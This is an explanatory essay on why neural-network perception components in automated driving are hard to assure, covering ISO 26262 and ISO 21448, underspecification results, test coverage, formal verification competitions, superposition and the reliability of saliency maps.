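# Black-box neural networks and safety assurance: why retraining to fix one failure can introduce others

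## What does safety assurance ask of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that acquires its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. It contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers use such networks for tasks that nobody can specify in full. The usual example in driving is recognising pedestrians in camera images. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that no one can describe how pedestrians look, in all their variety, well enough for a rule-based program to find one every time. Driver assistance and automated driving therefore depend on networks for perception, the stage that turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signs. Safety assurance, the work of showing with argument and evidence that a system's risk is acceptably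 low, developed around hardware and hand-written software. Neural networks are hardest to assure when engineers find a failure in a model that otherwise works well, because they must then change something whose workings they do not understand.

### How a network gets its behaviour

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function (the activation function). The result is the input to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixel values of an image, and the last layer outputs the prediction. A classifier usually predicts a probability for each possible label. The probability of label y given image x is written p(Y = y | X = x).

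Training sets the weights. Engineers collect N examples, each a pair of an image xᵢ and its correct annotation yᵢ, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the annotations. A common choice is L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over the examples, where θ stands for all the parameters. This loss is higher when the network gives the correct annotations lower probabilities. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew a little, and η is a small step size. In practice, each step uses only a small random sample of the examples, and training repeats the step many times. Retraining an existing network repeats this procedure with new or additional examples.

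This procedure does not reserve one group of weights for stop signs and another for pedestrians. The designers choose the layers, the loss and the data, but mostly do not determine beforehand which features the network extracts from an image. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that these features emerge in training.

### Two meanings of "black box"

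*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. The model may be proprietary, or it may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. A carmaker that buys a sign detector as a sealed component can only feed in images and read the answers, but the supplier could solve this by handing over the files. The supplier's own engineers can print every weight and follow all the arithmetic for a single image, yet they still cannot say why the detector mistook a stop sign for an advertisement. Deep networks tend to be black boxes in this second sense, which is the harder problem for safety because no contract or disclosure rule removes it.

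It is still unclear how permanent the difficulty is. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a paper on perception in automated driving, gives two possible causes. The difficulty may come from poor documentation and inadequate tools, or from the statistical and non-causal nature of the networks. Better engineering could fix the first but not the second.

### The chain of assurance for ordinary software

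Assurance of conventional software runs from hazard to requirement, design, code, test and evidence. It ends in a safety case, a written argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, discusses several cases, including the braking logic of the Airbus A320-200, in which these links are easy to follow.

Spoilers and thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway, but deploying them in the air could be catastrophic. Once engineers have identified this hazard, they know which software behaviours matter for safety. At this stage they choose to treat the software as a black box and consider only how its outputs could contribute to an accident. They often use fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The resulting requirement is that the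 software must deploy these devices only when the aircraft is on the ground. Everyone working on later stages can then check the software's behaviour against this requirement.

The designers had to translate "on the ground" into conditions that sensors could measure. In simplified form, the spoilers would deploy if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Deployment of the thrust reversers depended on the weight condition alone. If a translation like this is sound, an engineer can conclude that software meeting the detailed conditions also meets the original requirement.

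On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to the right to counter an expected cross-wind that turned out to be a tail-wind. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid over the water without reaching 72 knots. Neither of the software's two conditions for braking was met, so it did not deploy the braking devices. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software had met its specification exactly. The error was in the two conditions, which anyone could read.

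The next stages, code and test, involve both verification and validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains verification as checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking that they built the right system. The A320 software would have passed verification but failed validation. Passing tests shows that the code meets its requirements under the conditions tested, but that conclusion quickly becomes less reliable outside them. Investigators of the lost Mars Polar Lander thought a software error had probably shut down the descent engines too early. Hawkins and colleagues count inadequate testing among the contributing factors, because the tests had not stressed the software enough with brief, spurious signals from the touchdown sensors.

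Software can also behave dangerously in ways that no requirement anticipated. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false indications and dangerous autopilot activity after a second accelerometer failed. The cause was a design decision. When the unit that processed the accelerometer data shut down and restarted, its software no longer recognised that another accelerometer had failed four years earlier, so it resumed using that accelerometer's readings. Engineers could state this cause in a sentence and identify the part of the design responsible.

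*A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, by Hawkins and Kelly, proposes that engineers can judge whether evidence is sufficient only by asking how well it supports explicit claims, which a safety case sets out. Accumulating test results is therefore not enough to make a safety argument. A claim needs more evidence when more of the risk depends on the software. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer had no further safeguard behind it, so it needed the highest level of assurance, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the computer could meet a lower level of assurance. A carmaker could apply the same reasoning to a camera-based neural network backed up by radar, provided that the two do not fail together.

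### Hazards from a system with no fault

Two companion standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, divide this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Malfunctions include broken circuits and programming errors that make software depart from its specification. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it.

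ISO 21448 covers the case in which that assumption fails. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor range that is too short. The system can then cause harm while every part works as built. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one possible cause, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

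Functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 apply when a hardware or software fault corrupts a neural network's computation, while safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF, ISO 21448) applies when the computation runs correctly but the answer is still wrong. This roughly follows the division in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022). The boundary is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. The wording may also change, since ISO's catalogue (ISO, 2022) lists the current edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

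The standard also supplies a model of cause and effect, which Abrecht and colleagues apply to a car that must stop at an intersection with a stop sign. The car's sign detector is brittle, meaning that a change to the image that leaves its meaning intact can cause a large change in the prediction. This brittleness causes a functional insufficiency, which has no effect on most drives. Then the car encounters a triggering condition, in this case an adversarial patch, which is a pattern designed to mislead networks. The patch activates the insufficiency, and the detector misses the sign. In the standard's terms, this is an output insufficiency, a wrong output from one element of the system. If nothing else in the car compensates, the car drives through the intersection without stopping. Only this last step, at the level of the vehicle, counts as hazardous behaviour, and it causes harm only if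 someone is in the car's path.

A deliberate patch fits ISO 21448 somewhat awkwardly, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The same authors also give a version without an attacker. The car encounters a stop sign of a new design, and the network fails to recognise it because its training data contained no signs like it. Here the new sign is the triggering condition, and the gap in training is the source of the insufficiency. The outcome also depends on the kind of mistake, because if the network confuses the new sign with another sign that requires stopping, the car stops and no hazard arises.

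In both versions the engineers would see the same error, a missed stop sign. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that working on the wrong output alone will not be enough, because different triggering conditions can cause it and each may need its own countermeasure. For instance, training on adversarial examples may help against patches but has no obvious benefit for an unfamiliar sign. The engineers also cannot count on finding such weaknesses by inspection beforehand. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on deep networks in highly automated driving, describes them as systematic but latent, and hard to detect until particular data turn them into measurable errors.

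### What the engineers must show, and what happens when a failure turns up

Burton writes the safety requirement on a learned component as a contract. A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions about the operating environment, and G(i, M(i)) means that the system M's output for i satisfies the safety guarantees. The ideal requirement is that G(i, M(i)) holds for every input i that satisfies A(i). For a sign detector, A might limit the distance and the weather, and G might limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss a sign.

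Nobody can prove this for every image that a car might record. Burton therefore weakens it, in line with the quantitative acceptance criteria of ISO 21448, to a statement about probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

The probability covers the inputs that occur in the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that the system is designed for. AC is the lowest acceptable probability. As an illustration, an AC of 0.9999 would allow an average of one violation in 10,000 qualifying inputs. Engineers estimate the probability from tests and support the estimate with other evidence, such as an analysis of the model's known weaknesses. Both the contract and the evidence apply to one particular M with a specific set of parameters.

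Suppose a test drive turns up the unfamiliar stop sign. The engineers have the image and the wrong output, and they want to find the cause. The Boeing 777 investigators could trace their failure to the 72-knot condition, but engineers usually can't trace a network's failure to a specific condition. Willers and colleagues report that it is hardly possible to derive a causal relation between the input data and the prediction, and that finding the causes of failure is difficult and sometimes infeasible, which hampers fault tree analysis and similar methods.

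The carmaker can leave the network unchanged and add a second sensor, install a monitor for unfamiliar inputs or restrict where the system may operate. These measures lower the risk to the vehicle, but the network still fails on the sign. To make the network itself handle the sign, developers usually collect images of it and retrain. According to the National Academies, systems that encounter novelty in an open world have a continuing need for an outer loop in which developers detect new phenomena, gather data on them and train the system to deal with them.

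Retraining, however, can change any of the network's weights at each gradient step, rather than adding a separate rule for the new sign. The same weights also help produce the outputs for pedestrians, lane markings and the old stop signs, so a correction can change outputs that the engineers wanted to keep. Standards and regulators impose duties when a network is changed in this way, but the technical problem would exist without them, because the retrained network is a different M in Burton's contract and the tests in the safety case were run on the old one.

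## Why do specification and testing methods for ordinary software fall short?

Many methods for assuring ordinary software depend on reducing a requirement to explicit conditions on the software's inputs. The designers of the A320's braking logic, for example, reduced "on the ground" to a weight and a wheel speed. These conditions failed on a wet runway in Warsaw, but reviewers could read them, testers could derive test cases from them, and anyone could compare the code with them. Nobody has managed to reduce "detect every pedestrian within 10 metres" to conditions on the pixels of a camera image.

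### Why "pedestrian" resists complete rules

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examine how far written rules can specify a pedestrian detector, which they treat as a function F that takes an image I and returns yes or no. A sufficient condition guarantees a pedestrian, so if I satisfies it, then F(I) = yes. A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, so if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies it. A complete definition would need conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

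A sufficient condition for identifying an object as a person might be that it is upright and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. This leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone who has lost an arm and someone whose head is hidden behind a van. A necessary condition might be a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres), which rules out lamp posts but not dogs or litter bins. Engineers can add rules to narrow the gap between the two conditions, but Salay and Czarnecki point to evidence that rules only partly capture the categories people use, and that people also need examples.

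The rules also have a deeper defect, which the two authors call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but these parts are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is.

The surroundings are as hard to specify as the pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an intersection, which planners can describe by its lanes, lights, signs and road users. But a camera-based detector also depends on illumination, weather, colour and texture, and at the pixel level the combinations are practically infinite. Any description of the operational design domain therefore stays coarse, and finer details enter development only because the recordings happen to contain them.

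Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. For example, a car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. Developers can specify obstacle detection precisely and program it with lidar or radar. Salay and Czarnecki propose that when developers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should program it instead of training a model to meet it. But detecting obstacles is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

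### Training data as a partial specification

For the remaining functions, data replace rules. The National Academies describe a learned component's training examples as its specification, and add that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their annotations. This assumption fails for the adversarial patches described earlier.

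A training set is a poor substitute for a written specification, even an incomplete one. The rule that pedestrians are under 8 feet tall applies to every image a car will record, but a training set gives the right answer only for the images in it. Training also provides no independent check because, as Salay and Czarnecki observe, it makes a model agree with its data as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. The world also changes after the data is collected. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, for example, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on them to label scooter riders as pedestrians.

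Partial rules are still useful alongside the data, and Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing the strongest partial specification that developers can find. One kind is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. If g shifts an image one pixel to the right, the detector F should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Developers can use such a rule to generate extra training images, test the finished network, or catch inconsistent outputs on the road.

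The two authors also want written requirements that reviewers can check the dataset against. A reviewer could confirm, for instance, that the data contain enough wheelchair users at night, but this would not show whether the network has learned to recognise wheelchair users at night.

### Equal test scores, different networks

Even a large, carefully built dataset does not determine which function the network will learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out test data from the same source. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it.

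To measure the effect, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, on strongly corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

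| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images gave little help in predicting accuracy on corrupted images, since the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. An engineer who picked the network with the best ordinary test score would have had no good reason to expect it to be the best on pixelated images.

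Two networks with the same score can also make different mistakes. On average, a pair of the ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The ObjectNet figure is high partly because all the networks did poorly on that test, and two wrong networks can give different wrong answers. The 16% is more troubling for assurance because it comes from the test on which the networks looked interchangeable.

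Underspecification explains only some of the failures. Average accuracy fell by about 56 points between ordinary and pixelated images, far more than the networks differed from one another, so most of that loss was a weakness they shared. Pre-training on a much larger dataset also helped. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pre-trained this way, pairs of copies disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images. The seed still mattered, since the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

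The same team found the effect in a medical system intended for real use. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

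Their remedy is to test explicitly for each behaviour that the application requires, because a good score on the ordinary test does not guarantee that behaviour. Engineers can test for pixelation or a new camera once they have thought of it, but they have no rule or test for conditions that nobody has thought of.

### Which ISO 26262 methods carry over

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists methods for developing safety-related software and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the risk, which the standard grades by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviews 75 of these techniques. It sorts the 34 that apply to individual software units by whether engineers could use them on a trained component unchanged, after adaptation, or not at all.

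About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all. A typical example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a set of weights. Many of the techniques that carried over unchanged, such as tests of boundary values, examine a component from outside. Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors, also carried over, because engineers can break a network's connections or alter its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues follow the logic step by step, would need adaptation.

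The 2018 study went further and measured which obstacle removes which methods. For each ASIL level a, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table gives the averages over the four levels.

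| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A network for a fully specified task would therefore keep nearly all the testing methods and lose about three-quarters of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector has both obstacles. Since a second obstacle cannot make a method usable again, the detector's scores should be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These numbers come from two researchers' judgement of the 2011 edition of the standard, and they measure how many methods remain, not how many faults those methods would find.

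Salay and Czarnecki note that developers of ordinary software can eliminate every error on inputs they have already tested. ISO 26262 relies on this, so a single failure on the test set is serious at every ASIL. For a trained network, however, a test error rate above zero is normal. Hardware engineers accept low failure rates because random physical faults are unavoidable, but ISO 26262 makes no such allowance for software.

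ISO 21448 and the newer ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety, now complement ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for them with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The perception software might wrongly classify the car as within the feature's operational design domain and allow the feature to start. The paper rates this hazard below ASIL A under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for the car, but finds that it calls for further risk assessment under ISO 21448. A company relying on ISO 26262 alone could therefore omit the demanding software methods entirely for a component that can contribute to a crash.

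### Review and test coverage

Reviewers of conventional software trace a requirement to a software unit and then to particular lines of code. In the A320's software, a reviewer could point to the comparison with 72 knots. A pedestrian detector has no line of code for wheelchair users, because its code performs the same arithmetic for every image and its weights determine what it recognises. Salay and Czarnecki remark that people would make excellent reviewers of a pedestrian detector if they could read its logic, since everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

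Tracing also helps engineers judge whether they have tested enough. ISO 26262 lists three measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the code. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that they reach. The most demanding is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself.

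The simplified A320 rule shows why this is useful. To satisfy MC/DC, the testers must show that the load on one gear can decide the outcome. They need a case in which the other gear carries its load, the wheels turn slowly and the spoilers stay shut, which was the aircraft's state at Warsaw. The software would have passed the test, but an engineer would have seen the dangerous case and could have questioned it.

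Branch coverage is far less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software. Each neuron in a network computes a sum, and many networks then apply an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A simple implementation does this with one conditional inside a loop over all the neurons. Processing a single image will normally execute every statement and take both branches many times. Coverage therefore reaches 100% whether the image shows a pedestrian or an empty road, and testing more images cannot raise it.

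Researchers have therefore proposed measures that look at the neurons themselves. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test) / (all neurons)

Low neuron coverage means that the tests have left parts of the network inactive. High coverage is harder to interpret because, unlike a line of code, which can be wrong by itself, a neuron contributes to an answer only in combination with others. A handful of images may be enough to activate every neuron in a 100-neuron layer at least once, but the layer has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. Even at 100% neuron coverage, the network could miss a stop sign because of a pattern that none of the tests produced. Neuron coverage would support a safety claim only if tests with higher coverage also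 found more real faults, which its definition does not guarantee.

Salay and Czarnecki accept neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC as candidates for the structural measures that the standard requires. However, they require any test cases created to raise coverage to meet the dataset requirements too. Otherwise, testers could raise coverage with images that no car would encounter. They also want engineers to check why each test passed or failed. The National Academies describe a system that passed for the wrong reason, distinguishing bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background.

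### What a formal verifier proves

Formal verification replaces sampled tests with a mathematical proof. An engineer gives the verifier a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition the outputs must meet. The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample. If it can do neither in the available time, the result is inconclusive.

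The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness. Starting from an image x with correct label y, the engineer chooses a small distance ε and asks the verifier to prove:

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the network's label for x′ is y

Here i indexes the colour values of the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, setting ε to 1/255 lets each value move up or down by at most one step of 8-bit colour. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the region can contain up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, which is too many to test individually, but a single proof covers them all.

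Activation functions make verification computationally demanding. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs it adds together. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. A fast method bounds each neuron separately. Each can reach 1, so the method can guarantee only that the sum is at most 2, and the proof fails. The property is still true, because the two neurons are never active together. A verifier can prove it by splitting the region at x = 0 and checking each half, where the sum is at most 1.

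Each neuron that could be active or inactive within the region can require another split, so n such neurons produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Larger networks have more neurons, and a larger ε leaves more of them undecided. Leading tools combine fast bounds with selective splitting, which avoids many of the cases but doesn't change the worst case.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives an idea of which problems researchers consider worth attempting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers used 25 sets of problems that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,618 individual problems and 553 networks, which range from about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The following sets appeared in both years.

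| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controlled system stays stable |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 in every colour value |
| Estimator of an aircraft component's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor changes have limited effect, the estimate moves in the expected direction, or it stays in an expected range |
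| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

Tools were given problems of these sizes, but that does not mean they can handle them routinely. The entire VGG-16 set in 2026 had 18 problems, with a combined time limit of six hours. The networks in the transformer problems were kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks classified only about 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. A proof for one of them would establish that its answer stays the same under small changes to a particular image, even though the network misclassifies more than a third of test images.

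The proofs also describe a slightly idealised network, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round at every step. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the competition's rules for checking counterexamples, but they concede that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

Faster tools will help with larger networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the 2026 runner-up, a verifier called vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. But greater speed won't provide the missing definition of a pedestrian. To prove that the detector responds whenever a pedestrian is present, engineers would need a formula that is true for all images containing pedestrians and false for all others. If they had this formula, they could use it as the detector instead of the network. Local robustness avoids this problem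 by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, so it covers only images close to known examples.

One set of problems in the competition comes closer to a property about the world, because it concerns vehicles and distances rather than small changes to pixels. Its proposers joined two networks, one that generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and one that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a range of distances and of four other numbers that control the scene. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so a second trained network now defines what counts as a vehicle, and nobody has specified that network either.

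Another approach is to verify how the whole controlled system behaves. A separate competition reported by Sasaki et al. (2026) covers networks that act as controllers in a feedback loop. Engineers can use physical quantities to define properties such as keeping a safe distance. If the network receives those quantities directly, the proof does not need the term "pedestrian", but if it receives camera images, engineers again need a formal account of how the scene determines the pixels.

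The National Academies conclude that formal methods cover only narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large deep networks, which forces engineers back to testing. The 138-million-parameter problems suggest that the limit on size is less firm than this implies, but the competitions support the conclusion that the properties covered are narrow, at least for image recognition. A proof, like a test result, applies only to the exact weights that the verifier examined.

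### How different is complex conventional software?

A sceptic could reply that large conventional programs have the same problems: nobody has specified them completely, no single person understands them, and no team has tested every input. Daniel Becker grants much of this in *Of Sisyphus and Heracles*, a 2021 Lamarr Institute article on testing AI applications. Developers now release software in such short cycles that many applications are never finished and therefore never fully tested. Formal proof is usually practical only for deterministic programs of manageable complexity. Researchers hold a regular competition for tools that verify C and Java programs, described in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), but verifying some programs does not mean that every large program can be proved correct.

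Specialists in automated driving accept other parts of the objection. Abrecht and colleagues note that every automated driving system carries residual risk from unknown circumstances, whether or not it uses deep learning. Salay and colleagues add that, like most software, a learned component fails by giving a wrong output for some input, so existing methods for analysing the consequences of failure still apply.

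Pedestrian detectors are hard to specify because "pedestrian" has no precise definition, whether or not the detector uses a neural network. Programmers who wrote one by hand would have to put their own guesses into the code, but their colleagues could read those guesses. A reviewer who saw a height limit of 8 feet could object that a person might be standing on a cart. A neural network may have learned an equally bad rule, but a reviewer couldn't find it by reading the network because the rule isn't written out anywhere.

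Large ordinary programs also cannot be tested on every input and are also hard to prove correct, so neural networks differ from them in these respects only by degree. A large program may also be too big for any one person to understand, but a team can divide it into units with separate requirements and assign people who understand each one. A network's layers are also parts, but Salay and colleagues describe them as a generic platform on which training implements the actual function. Dividing a network into layers therefore does not help a team decide who should review a particular function, such as recognizing wheelchair users.

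Conventional software and neural networks differ more sharply in reproducibility. Developers who build a conventional program twice from the same source code with the same tools normally expect the same behaviour. The 50 ResNet-50 networks shared their design and data, yet their predictions differed even on ordinary test images. Engineers can fix the random seed to reproduce a particular network, although Becker notes that parallel computation can introduce further randomness. Fixing the seed doesn't give them a reason to choose that seed over another, because the data and the test score support many networks equally well.

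Finally, when programmers repair one unit of a well-structured program, they can use its interfaces to work out which other units the change might affect. They rerun old tests because they sometimes get this wrong. By contrast, Salay and colleagues warn that any functional units people identify inside a trained model are unstable, and that retraining on a slightly different dataset can rearrange them arbitrarily.

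## Why can a discovered failure usually not be explained?

When a conventional program gives a wrong output, a programmer can usually reproduce the error, pause the program and compare each intermediate value with what it should be. If the wheel speed is right when it enters a function and wrong when it leaves, the fault is in that function, and further comparisons narrow it down to a line of code. Engineers can also rerun a neural network on the image of the missed stop sign and record the output of every neuron. But they have nothing to compare the recording with, because nobody specified what a particular neuron in the fifth layer should output for a stop sign.

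According to *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020), failures are difficult to explain because of the layered structure of neural networks. Debugging and root cause analysis depend on understanding a system's logic, which the layers make difficult.

### A wrong output without a faulty part

Suppose the last layer of a toy sign detector multiplies two neuron outputs, a₁ and a₂, by the weights 2 and −3, and reports a stop sign if the sum is positive. A real stop sign produces a₁ = a₂ = 1, so the sum is −1 and the detector misses the sign. Raising the first weight to 3.5 or the second to −1.5 would correct the error, since either change alone makes the sum 0.5. The failing image therefore gives engineers no reason to blame one weight rather than the other.

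Which weight the engineers raise can affect the detector's results on other images. An advertising poster that produces a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 1 has a sum of −1.4, so the detector correctly reports no stop sign. If engineers raise the first weight, the sum becomes −0.2 and the detector still reports no stop sign. If they raise the second, the sum becomes 0.1 and the detector wrongly reports a stop sign. In a real network, engineers have to choose among thousands or millions of shared weights.

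The neurons are no easier to interpret than the weights. A network tends to use a distributed representation, in which something like a red octagon is a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. A network can also represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress lists of numbers and then reconstruct them. When only a few features were present at a time, the networks made room for the extra features by using overlapping patterns.

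An example with two neurons and three features shows how this works. The patterns for features A, B and C are three directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies each neuron's output by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the next layer correctly measures 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, their patterns sum to (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements for A and B are only 0.5 each. A later neuron that responds only to measurements of at least 0.6 would miss both features.

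The network in this example handles each feature correctly when it occurs alone and fails only when two occur together. An engineer looking for a neuron that represents only A would not find one, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to both B and C. Interference between features is only one possible cause of a perception failure, but it shows how a network can fail without a broken part.

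### What an explanation would have to provide

An explanation of a failure is useful for assurance if engineers can use it to predict which other inputs will cause failures and to find a fix that doesn't harm other behaviour. In the Boeing 777 incident, the explanation let engineers expect problems whenever the unit restarted after an earlier accelerometer failure, and see that the software needed to keep its record of that failure through a restart.

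A proposed condition C, such as a low sun behind the sign, predicts failure well if P(failure | C) is high and P(failure | not C) is low. If the network also correctly handles many images that meet C, then C predicts little, even if every known failure meets it.

### Saliency maps

The most common tools for explaining an image classifier are saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Fahmy and colleagues use, instead starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers. For neuron i in one layer and the neurons l in the next, the relevance R is:

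Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σⱼ zⱼₗ) · Rₗ

Here zᵢₗ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron l, and j runs over all the neurons in the same layer as i. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a later neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. In one example, a network classifies where a driver is looking, and the resulting map highlights the pupil and part of the eyelid.

Such maps can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Simple gradient maps changed, as did maps from a method called Grad-CAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM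 hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without any training.

Some versions of LRP have a similar weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that many methods of this family produce maps that barely depend on the weights of the later layers. This happens because some versions count only positive contributions. Each backward step then multiplies the relevance by non-negative numbers, and after enough steps the pattern is nearly the same whichever output the calculation started from. Fahmy and colleagues' example rule for linear layers is of this kind, using only positive weights. Their maps may therefore reflect the image more than the decision, although the effect could be weaker in the fairly shallow networks they mostly studied.

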